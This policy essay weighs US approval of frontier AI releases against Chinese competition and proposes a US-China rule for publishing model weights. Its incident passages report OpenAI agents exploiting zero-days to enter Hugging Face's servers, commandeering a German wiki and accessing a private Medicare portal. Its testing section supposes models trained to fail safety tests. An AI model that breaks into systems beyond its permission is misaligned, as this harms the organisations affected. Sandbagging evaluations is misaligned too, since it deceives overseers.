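Approval might prevent misuse for longer with biological weapons than with hacking. The measured lags are for hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. If it is longer, refusing a model would protect the public until Chinese models caught up. A government that refused a model because of its biological abilities would need to test the leading open-weight models on the same tasks, which is easy once the weights are public.

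Delaying an American model until its developer has corrected its faults still prevents accidents, even if a comparable model can be downloaded. The benefit is smaller if customers use a Chinese model in the meantime and it causes accidents as often. When assessing the risk of accidents, a regulator should therefore consider the substitute's reliability rather than its capability.

A developer's own use of a model also poses dangers that don't depend on what people can download, but release approval does not prevent them. OpenAI was running an internal test in July 2026 when its models got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Truth on the Market, the models combined several zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed) and could then run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A rule on releases could not have prevented this, because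 OpenAI had not released the models. Lawfare criticises a review focused on deployment for the same reason, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from use inside companies.

A long hold could add to this danger. The company would still have the model and good reason to use it, for example to write code or train a successor, while fewer outsiders could discover its faults. The August framework partly addresses this by requiring developers to limit and log their employees' access during the 30-day review. A refusal that lasted for months would need similar rules throughout.

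### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction can even make matters worse. If people can't get an advanced model or an alternative through a supervised service, some will turn to informal channels or to providers that Western governments don't regulate. The authorities then see less of what people are doing. The paper is about limits on open-weight models, but the same could happen when Washington holds back a closed one.

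There is good evidence that people use AI tools despite bans. The paper cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But those employees were presumably trying to get their work done, so the survey shows how ordinary users respond to a ban and provides little evidence about attackers.

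Driving attackers to other models matters for misuse only if they would otherwise have used a service where someone might catch them. A skilled group that knows it can have a private copy has little reason to use a monitored service, so a hold on the American model hardly changes its behaviour. But an American company might catch careless or less skilled attackers who would go unnoticed on a foreign host that keeps no records. Losing that chance is a reason not to prolong a refusal after a comparable model is public, but it is a weak argument against a 30-day review, which ends before most people would bother to switch.

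The paper accepts that restriction can work better when people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised, monitored cloud access. The trusted-partner stage of the June order provides one, but only for organisations that the government and the developer choose. These may not include a small security firm or the volunteer maintainer of a widely used program. Anthropic lets verified security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. Extending such access to restricted models would give more defenders a reason to stay with a supervised service, and it would let some of the people who have to do the repairs use those models.

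## Whether competition from China makes approval too costly to keep

The competition argument is about paying customers, who outnumber attackers among the people who leave a restricted American model. Premise 5 is that approval delays American developers and loses them sales. Premise 6 is that these delays and lost sales shrink the American lead and weaken political support for the controls. The June shutdown probably sent some business to Chinese models, but those models had already been gaining customers for months because they were cheap. The prediction that political support would weaken failed in autumn 2026, when support for controls grew while Chinese models kept improving.

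### Usage during the June shutdown

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between hundreds of models, so changes in demand appear there quickly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's weekly share of the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent to models in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

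| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change from 9–15 June, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.0% | −6.1 |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | −1.8 |

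Between the week of Fable 5's launch and the end of June, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points and Zhipu's rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Zhipu took most of what Anthropic lost. The figures don't establish this, because the other four Chinese companies lost more than Zhipu gained, which left the five down 1.8 points together, and companies outside the table gained almost 5 points. The data also seem incomplete. The eight companies in the table account for nearly all the traffic in early June, but a separate count by Forkast gives 13.9 per cent to Alibaba's Qwen, which is not among them.

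The size of Anthropic's loss depends on which week it is measured from. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 32 trillion in the last. Anthropic's models accounted for 5.63 trillion tokens in that last week, 5 per cent fewer than in the week Fable 5 launched but over a fifth more than in the week before the launch. Anthropic may therefore have lost some growth because of the shutdown, but its older models went on selling.

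Zhipu would probably have gained users in June anyway, because people want to try a good new model. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the US government was not holding back any American model, and the Chinese share of global use still rose from 3 to 13 per cent within two months, according to RAND figures that *Quantitative Analysis* cites.

### The effect of price

Chinese models began gaining share on OpenRouter in March 2026, three months before the shutdown, and have since grown from a small fraction of usage to more than half, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Over a longer period, Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Forkast gives a lower figure of 46.4 per cent, against 35.7 per cent for American models. The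 counts cover different sets of models, but Chinese models lead in all of them.

The price difference is large enough to explain much of this. In June, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). *"Don't Sell!" As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market* (Kim, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese, led by V4 Flash, a lightweight DeepSeek model. Developers choose models like V4 Flash for large volumes of simple work, and few would have used Fable 5 for that work even without an export order.

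Differences in price also make token share a poor measure of lost income. Suppose that Chinese models produce 60 million of every 100 million tokens at V4 Pro's price, and American models produce the other 40 million at Fable 5's. Customers pay about $209 for the Chinese tokens and $2,000 for the American ones, so Chinese companies have 60 per cent of the traffic but about 9 per cent of the money. Most American models cost less than Fable 5, so the real gap is smaller, but Chinese companies' share of the money is still lower than their share of the traffic. Asplund found that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as cheap models replaced expensive ones.

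The percentage saved on a task can be smaller than the difference in price per token, because the cheaper model may use more tokens. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If GLM-5.2 cost a sixth as much per token, the customer would save a little over half on the task.

Other measures of adoption have similar limits. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, but cautions that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. Forkast reports that DeepSeek became the top trending vendor on an index of business spending by the payments company Ramp, but a vendor can top a trending list by growing fast from a small base.

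Anthropic, the company that the June order hurt most directly, did well afterwards. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that by September Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was overtaking OpenAI. It went public in November. Anthropic might still have earned more without the shutdown, and its success is weak evidence about how its rivals fared. But if the restriction had driven away many customers, the damage would probably have shown up first in Anthropic's accounts.

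### A scheduled review and a sudden shutdown

A 30-day review also costs developers revenue. Suppose an American company finishes a model four months before an equally good Chinese one is released, and can charge more during that time because nobody can download a substitute. If the Chinese developer does not depend on American models, a one-month hold removes a quarter of that period, or a seventh if the lag is seven months. The company loses less if it uses the month for tests it would have run anyway. It also loses little to its closest competitors, which are mostly other American companies with closed models and face the same review.

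The delays from holding each release for a month also do not add up, because the company can work on the next model during the hold. The tenth model still reaches customers only a month later than it would have without the holds.

Much of the harm from a sudden shutdown falls on customers. A business can plan around a July release if it knows the date, but it has to repair its own product if it loses a model overnight. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes advice given after the June order that companies should keep a second supplier's model ready and check export-control risk before they buy. A customer who follows this advice keeps paying for these precautions long after the government has lifted the order, and American developers lose some of that customer's loyalty. The research firm Forrester thought the immediate loss was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days,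 too short for companies to build much on it. Shutting down a model that businesses had used for a year would do more harm.

The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell between these two cases. The government restricted one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 vetted organisations, according to Forkast. Customers didn't lose access to a model they already used, but they also didn't know when to expect this one.

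Premise 5 is therefore true of both kinds of control, but the evidence of real damage comes from the June 2026 shutdown. People who cite that damage as an argument against a published, time-limited review are citing the effects of a different policy.

### Allies and other foreign customers

The June order gave foreign customers a particular reason for distrust because it singled them out by nationality. Several organisations quickly took advantage of this. A day after GLM-5.2 appeared, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these as responses to the order and conclude that it damaged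 trust in a way that will be hard to repair.

Some of this is advertising, since Sakana, Zhipu and Palantir all had products to sell to worried buyers. Rio's model can't have been a result of the order, because planning, training and publishing a model takes more than a few days, although the city may have timed its release. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, which also build on Qwen, come from a movement towards local control that had begun earlier.

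Malaysia had tried something similar in 2025, when it launched a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. Sharma recounts that it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The same essay describes Southeast Asian developers who mix American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country. They have reasons to distrust both, since Washington capped how much American computing power developing countries could buy in January 2025, then dropped the rule by May, and Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models in 2026.

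These hedges are still easy to reverse. A ministry that uses Qwen this year can switch to an American model next year, so Sharma describes it as still "a shopper". Switching could become harder as engineers learn Chinese tools and governments buy the chips and cloud services that go with them. Sharma compares this to Huawei's telephone networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. The comparison probably overstates the cost, because software is easier to replace than radio masts, but it shows why a small shift in 2026 might matter by 2030.

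Jacob Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, defended the order. He said the brief curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). That is a better reason for withholding a dangerous model from everyone than for cutting off only foreign customers, such as a bank in Tokyo, because hackers in the US could still use it. A review that applied equally to all customers would avoid most of the offence to allies, though they would still notice that another government decides what they can buy.

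### How the China argument changed the rules

The argument about competition from China has so far made American controls shorter and narrower but has not prevented them. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with each model, instead of the 90 in the draft that Trump pulled in May 2026. Fear of China may explain the change.

Members of the administration also kept using the argument while they restricted American models. On 23 or 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Trump's similar warnings were aimed largely at people who wanted to slow AI development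 or limit the building of data centres.

Fear of China can also be a reason for controls. In July Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap through distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Everyone in this debate wants the United States to stay ahead, so a call to stay ahead does not by itself show which policy the speaker prefers.

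The argument had its clearest effect on open models. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, the administration considered several measures against Chinese models. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned in a letter against broad restrictions on open models, Sharma reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the last week of July. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that the new review framework would exclude open models.

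The sequence suggests that lobbying worked, but no public document gives the administration's reason for the exemption. The three best-known signatories had an interest in it. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models and sells chips used to run other developers' models. Microsoft hosts open models on its cloud, and Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption may not last, because officials said at the same briefing that they were considering whether to include open models in the framework later (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

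### For and against the exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption for open models in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Oktenli argues that testing a closed model is meaningful because it stays the same product under its developer's control. An open model ends up with thousands of modified versions, so a federal test could be out of date within days and give users false comfort. Oktenli also argues that small developers, unlike large companies, can't afford months of compliance work, and that China would gain from any rule that made American open models slower or more expensive to release. Oktenli would rather test the systems people deploy, with their tools, passwords and network access.

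The point about modified versions holds for safeguards, which users can remove, but is less convincing for dangerous abilities. Further training can make a model better at hacking, as Zhipu showed with GLM-5.3, so a test before release gives only a minimum for the model's abilities. If that minimum is already too high, the government finds out while the developer can still keep the weights private. A framework that covers only state-of-the-art models would also put little burden on small companies, since very few of them can build one. Testing deployed systems is a good way to prevent accidents, but someone planning an attack will not submit a system for testing.

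Whether the exemption favours Chinese developers depends on the alternative. A rule that reviewed American open models and ignored Chinese ones would have helped Zhipu and Moonshot, so compared with that rule, the exemption helps their American competitors. But Washington could have taken up MacCarthy's proposal to make every open model pass a test before it enters the American market. Compared with that, the exemption helps the Chinese companies, because it lets their untested models compete with closed American models that have to wait. MacCarthy's rule would be harder to write and enforce, which may be why the administration settled for exempting all open models.

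### Support for American open models

Several proposals would have the US compete directly with Chinese open models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional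 and unpredictable. Regular releases would let many hosts compete to serve the same American model, which would push its price down towards the cost of computing.

This plan requires a form of approval for open weights, which the August framework does not. However, the schedule and the evaluation could conflict. If a model fails, the company either misses the date or faces pressure to pass the model. A company that fears distillation may be happy for its model to fail.

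*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes financial incentives instead. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers, payable only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This advance promise addresses investors' reluctance to fund a product that anyone can download for free. Agencies would prefer secure American open models when they need to run or adapt a model themselves. Closed developers could also sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

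Under these plans, requiring approval for closed models would drive away fewer foreign customers, because those who feared another shutdown could choose American weights that nobody can withdraw. The plans also carry the misuse risks of any published model. The added risk is small if the American model is no more capable than the best downloadable Chinese one, since attackers could already use that. It is much larger if the American model is more capable, because its weights would then undermine the controls. Releases would have to be timed to keep close enough to Chinese models to attract customers without passing them in dangerous abilities.

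### A model of the race

Premise 6 also includes a claim about safety: if approval uses up the American lead, American companies might end up racing closely with Chinese ones and taking more risks than before. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a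 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e. The leader's safety is:

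s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader chooses complete safety.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), again capped at 1. Below that cap, safety falls as the number of teams (n) or their enmity (e) rises. Surprisingly, disaster is less likely in this case than when every team knows all the capabilities. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster in the model is 75 per cent when nobody knows the capabilities and 83 per cent when everybody does. With five teams, the figures are 90 and 92 per cent. A team that can see it is close behind the leader has a reason to take risks,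 and in 2026 published test scores let everyone see how close the leaders were.

The formula supports the first half of the worry, that a smaller lead means fewer precautions. But it implies that enlarging the lead by weakening China may not increase safety if it also increases hostility. If chip controls raise Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 but make Beijing hostile enough to raise e from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety stays at one third.

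Several of the race model's assumptions fit release approval badly. The race ends when one team wins, whereas AI companies release one model after another. Teams' capabilities are fixed, so none can catch up by distillation. No government sets a minimum level of safety, and every precaution slows a team down. In practice, holding back a finished AI model for a month delays its sale, but the developer can keep training the next one, so its lead in development may hardly change. The race model is more useful for judging proposals to slow development itself.

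### Whether a lead can pay for caution

The idea that a lead gives developers time for safety predates the current dispute. Situational Awareness, an earlier series of essays on the race to superintelligence, held that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Anthropic similarly argued for a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. On this view, the lead is meant to be used for safety, and the dispute is over how much of it to use and when.

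In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that an extra year or two would be very useful now, but would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

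Under this plan, companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, according to the summary of the essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The race model gives the same limit when enmity, e, is 1, because the leader's precautions can then be no larger than its lead, Δ. With less enmity, the leader can take more precautions, because the follower would rather see a safe American success than risk a disaster to win.

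Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but considers a "lead" too vague a basis for policy. A country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robots, factories or energy, and a small advantage in models does not automatically become military power. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or the American AI effort if it thought an American advantage was about to become permanent. A very large lead could therefore provoke China, a risk that the race model leaves out.

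Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore slow down for safety and catch up later. Slowing down might also save time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October.

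If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack estimates, the Chinese lag should have grown by most of a month every month. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. The lag may have grown slowly because following is easier than leading and Chinese companies could learn from American models, so Parrack's estimate may still be right for two laboratories working alone. But American companies do not yet have that advantage in practice, and they would need to stop much of the copying before they could rely on it.

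Whether a delay repeats matters more than how long it lasts. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Suppose a new generation takes six months and a 60-day wait adds two months to each. An independent Chinese developer would then gain two months per generation and close a four-month gap in two generations. The loss would be smaller if the company could do other useful work while it waited. A lead of some months is comfortably enough to absorb a 30-day release review, but repeated delays in development would use it up unless Chinese developers slow down as well.

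Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. In late November it adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think a delay of some weeks would give China the market.

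### Why support for controls grew

Support for controls seems to have held up in the second half of 2026, though it should have fallen if premise 6 were right about politics. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and in August Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Critics argued that slowing down would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, who was posting about winning the race that same week. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

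Accidents at American companies seem to have been the main cause. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents over the summer. OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Parrack reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Amodei gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for the change of mind. The other is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors. Neither reason has much to do with what people can download from China, and a better Chinese model would not make OpenAI's agents safer.

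Self-interest may have played a part. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down together. That advantage doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, were receptive too.

Voters also had complaints about data centres. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions on them at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates who promised tougher rules for data centres won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Anger about electricity bills makes it less popular to defend the industry, though it doesn't necessarily mean voters support testing AI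 models.

The autumn still only partly tests premise 6. Politicians were supporting rules that had not yet lost any company a sale, at a time when Anthropic was making money. None of the three bills was law, and each would need the signature of a president who often invokes the race with China. Opinion might change if a binding rule delayed an American model by three months and a Chinese company took its customers.

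The China argument also remains strong among people who want controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he still asks Congress for mandatory testing and speed limits. Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the day Senator Schiff introduced the strictest of the three bills.

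## Whether the United States and China could agree on limits to release

A limit that binds both countries would answer the bypass argument most directly, because the argument fails if Chinese developers cannot publish what Washington is holding back. Washington cannot impose such a limit on China, and Beijing has so far used its export rules to register releases rather than stop them. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of incidents, but their published statements set no limit on releases.

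### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but the visit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

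The White House said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. The Chinese version refers to AI instead and is otherwise almost identical. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as one of eight outcomes, alongside tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, went slightly further, saying the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is the harm the bypass argument is about, but Wang did not say how the two countries would prevent it.

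The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It reports Xi's proposal that the countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump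 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

None of the official American or Chinese wording on AI from September mentions model weights or sets conditions for releasing a model, open or closed. Neither does the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

The incident channel could still be useful. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country causes serious trouble. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A developer could switch off a closed model while the other country prepared, but if the model's weights had been published, a warning would only tell the other country what to defend against. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay for the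 Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

A joint rule could be useful even if every developer means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, any of twenty advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If members act whenever their own estimate is favourable, the most optimistic member decides for the group. The larger the group, the further that member's estimate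 is likely to be from the truth.

Publishing weights fits this description well. Suppose eight developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each developer's chance of error would have to fall to about 1.3 per cent.

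Developers' judgements are not fully independent, because they read the same research and run many of the same tests. Suppose that all eight share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance of a wrongful release is 10 per cent when they share a judgement and 57 per cent when they judge independently, so the overall chance is about 33 per cent.

Correlation helps less when it arises because some dangers are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see. Suppose dangerous models are split evenly between obvious cases, which each developer misjudges 1 per cent of the time, and hard cases, which each misjudges 19 per cent of the time. Each developer is still wrong 10 per cent of the time on average.

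| How the eight developers judge | Chance that one given developer publishes wrongly | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 57% |
| One shared judgement half the time | 10% | 33% |
| One shared judgement every time | 10% | 10% |
| Independently, on obvious cases | 1% | 8% |
| Independently, on hard cases | 19% | 81% |
| Average of obvious and hard cases | 10% | 45% |

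The risk averages 45 per cent, which is lower than 57 per cent, but it is 81 per cent for the hard cases. A joint rule would be most valuable for those models, and the two governments' experts would also be most likely to disagree about them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a member of such a group should ask why nobody else has acted. If seven others could have published and did not, they may know a reason not to. This advice is hard to apply to AI, because most American developers keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. Zhipu can infer almost nothing about whether publishing a model's weights would be dangerous from Anthropic's decision not to publish them. Developers also gain users and investment by publishing, so they will err more often toward too little caution than too much.

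According to the same paper, the curse also works in reverse when any member can block something good. If Washington and Beijing could each veto any release, and each independently refused one safe model in five, together they would block 36 per cent of safe models. A joint rule therefore has to guard against needless refusals as well as reckless releases.

### How a joint rule could work

A rule of this kind might have four steps:

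1. A developer that plans to publish a model notifies both governments and gives them a digital fingerprint of its files.
2. Testers whom both governments accept measure the model against an agreed threshold of dangerous capability.
3. If the model is below the threshold, the developer publishes it at once. If it is above, the developer waits for a fixed period while defenders in both countries use the model or its test results to prepare.
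4. When the period ends, the developer may publish unless both governments agree to extend it.

The last step deals with the veto problem by preventing either government from blocking a release indefinitely. But it would also make the rule weak where no defence is ready for a capability, such as serious help with a biological weapon. The two governments might prefer a flat ban on releasing models with such a capability.

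Agreeing on the threshold would be hard. Neither country's existing numerical threshold is suitable. China's draft export list sets its threshold at 2 trillion weights, which would leave out GLM-5.3, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could leave out an efficiently trained model. The June executive order uses a measure of hacking ability instead, but the benchmark is classified and the National Security Agency applies it. The United States would not share that test with China, which would not accept results it could not check.

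Scientists from both countries have at least agreed on what to measure. In March 2024 a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. They agreed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The statement describes harms, but a regulator would need test scores to decide whether a model had crossed a line. Under an agreed test, for example, a model might cross the cyberattack line if it completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in a set share of attempts.

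A threshold could also be relative, so that a developer may publish any model no more dangerous than those people can already download. This avoids pointless restrictions. But if the rule allowed models to be even slightly more dangerous than that, each release could raise the limit for the next. With a margin of 5 per cent, ten successive releases could raise the limit by 63 per cent.

### Tests both sides could trust

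Governments can test a foreign model before its developer publishes the weights, as CAISI and UK AISI did with China's Kimi K3. Chinese officials would find it harder to test the leading American models, which are closed and whose developers would be reluctant to give them a version with its safeguards off. Both sides might accept testers from a third country.

Developers now advertise high test scores. If a joint rule delayed the release of high-scoring models by months, developers would have reason to make a model look weak, by submitting an early version or training it to fail the tests.

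The fingerprint in the first step helps detect substitution. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the model's files, and changing even one weight changes the string. Once the developer publishes the model, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the files are the ones the testers examined. Anyone can also rerun the tests, and if the published model does much better than the official result, the developer will have to explain why. These checks come too late to stop that model's release, but a bad result would damage a developer that wanted its next model approved.

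A fingerprint can't show how much further training will add to a model's abilities, and in GLM-5.3's case further training added a great deal. Testers would therefore need to train the model further themselves before measuring it and set the threshold low enough to leave a margin.

### The waiting period and other countries

A rule requiring a 90-day wait before weights are released would have delayed the Chinese releases of 2026 by different amounts. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the service, so the rule would have added 79 days. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and its weights were public by 22 October. Counting from the announcement, the rule would have held them until 12 November, at least three weeks longer. At the rate volunteer maintainers were then patching the flaws Anthropic had reported, they would have fixed about 70 more in three weeks. Waiting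 achieves much more if defenders get the model or the test results on the first day.

An agreement between the United States and China could be useful even though it would not bind developers in France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates. If six of the eight developers in the earlier example were American or Chinese and the rule stopped all six from publishing wrongly, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 57 to 19 per cent. The two countries also have influence over the other two developers, because they host the main sites where developers share weights and American companies design most of the chips used to train large models. Developers elsewhere might reasonably object to following a rule they had no part in writing, so the agreement would probably need to let other countries join.

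### Breaches that everyone can see

A limit on releasing weights would be easier to verify than a limit on training. To detect secret training, a foreign government would have to find the data centre and work out what it was doing, whereas testers in the other country can download published weights and start measuring them within hours of release. Violations would also be easier to detect than in arms control, but nobody can take back published weights the way a country can dismantle excess missiles.

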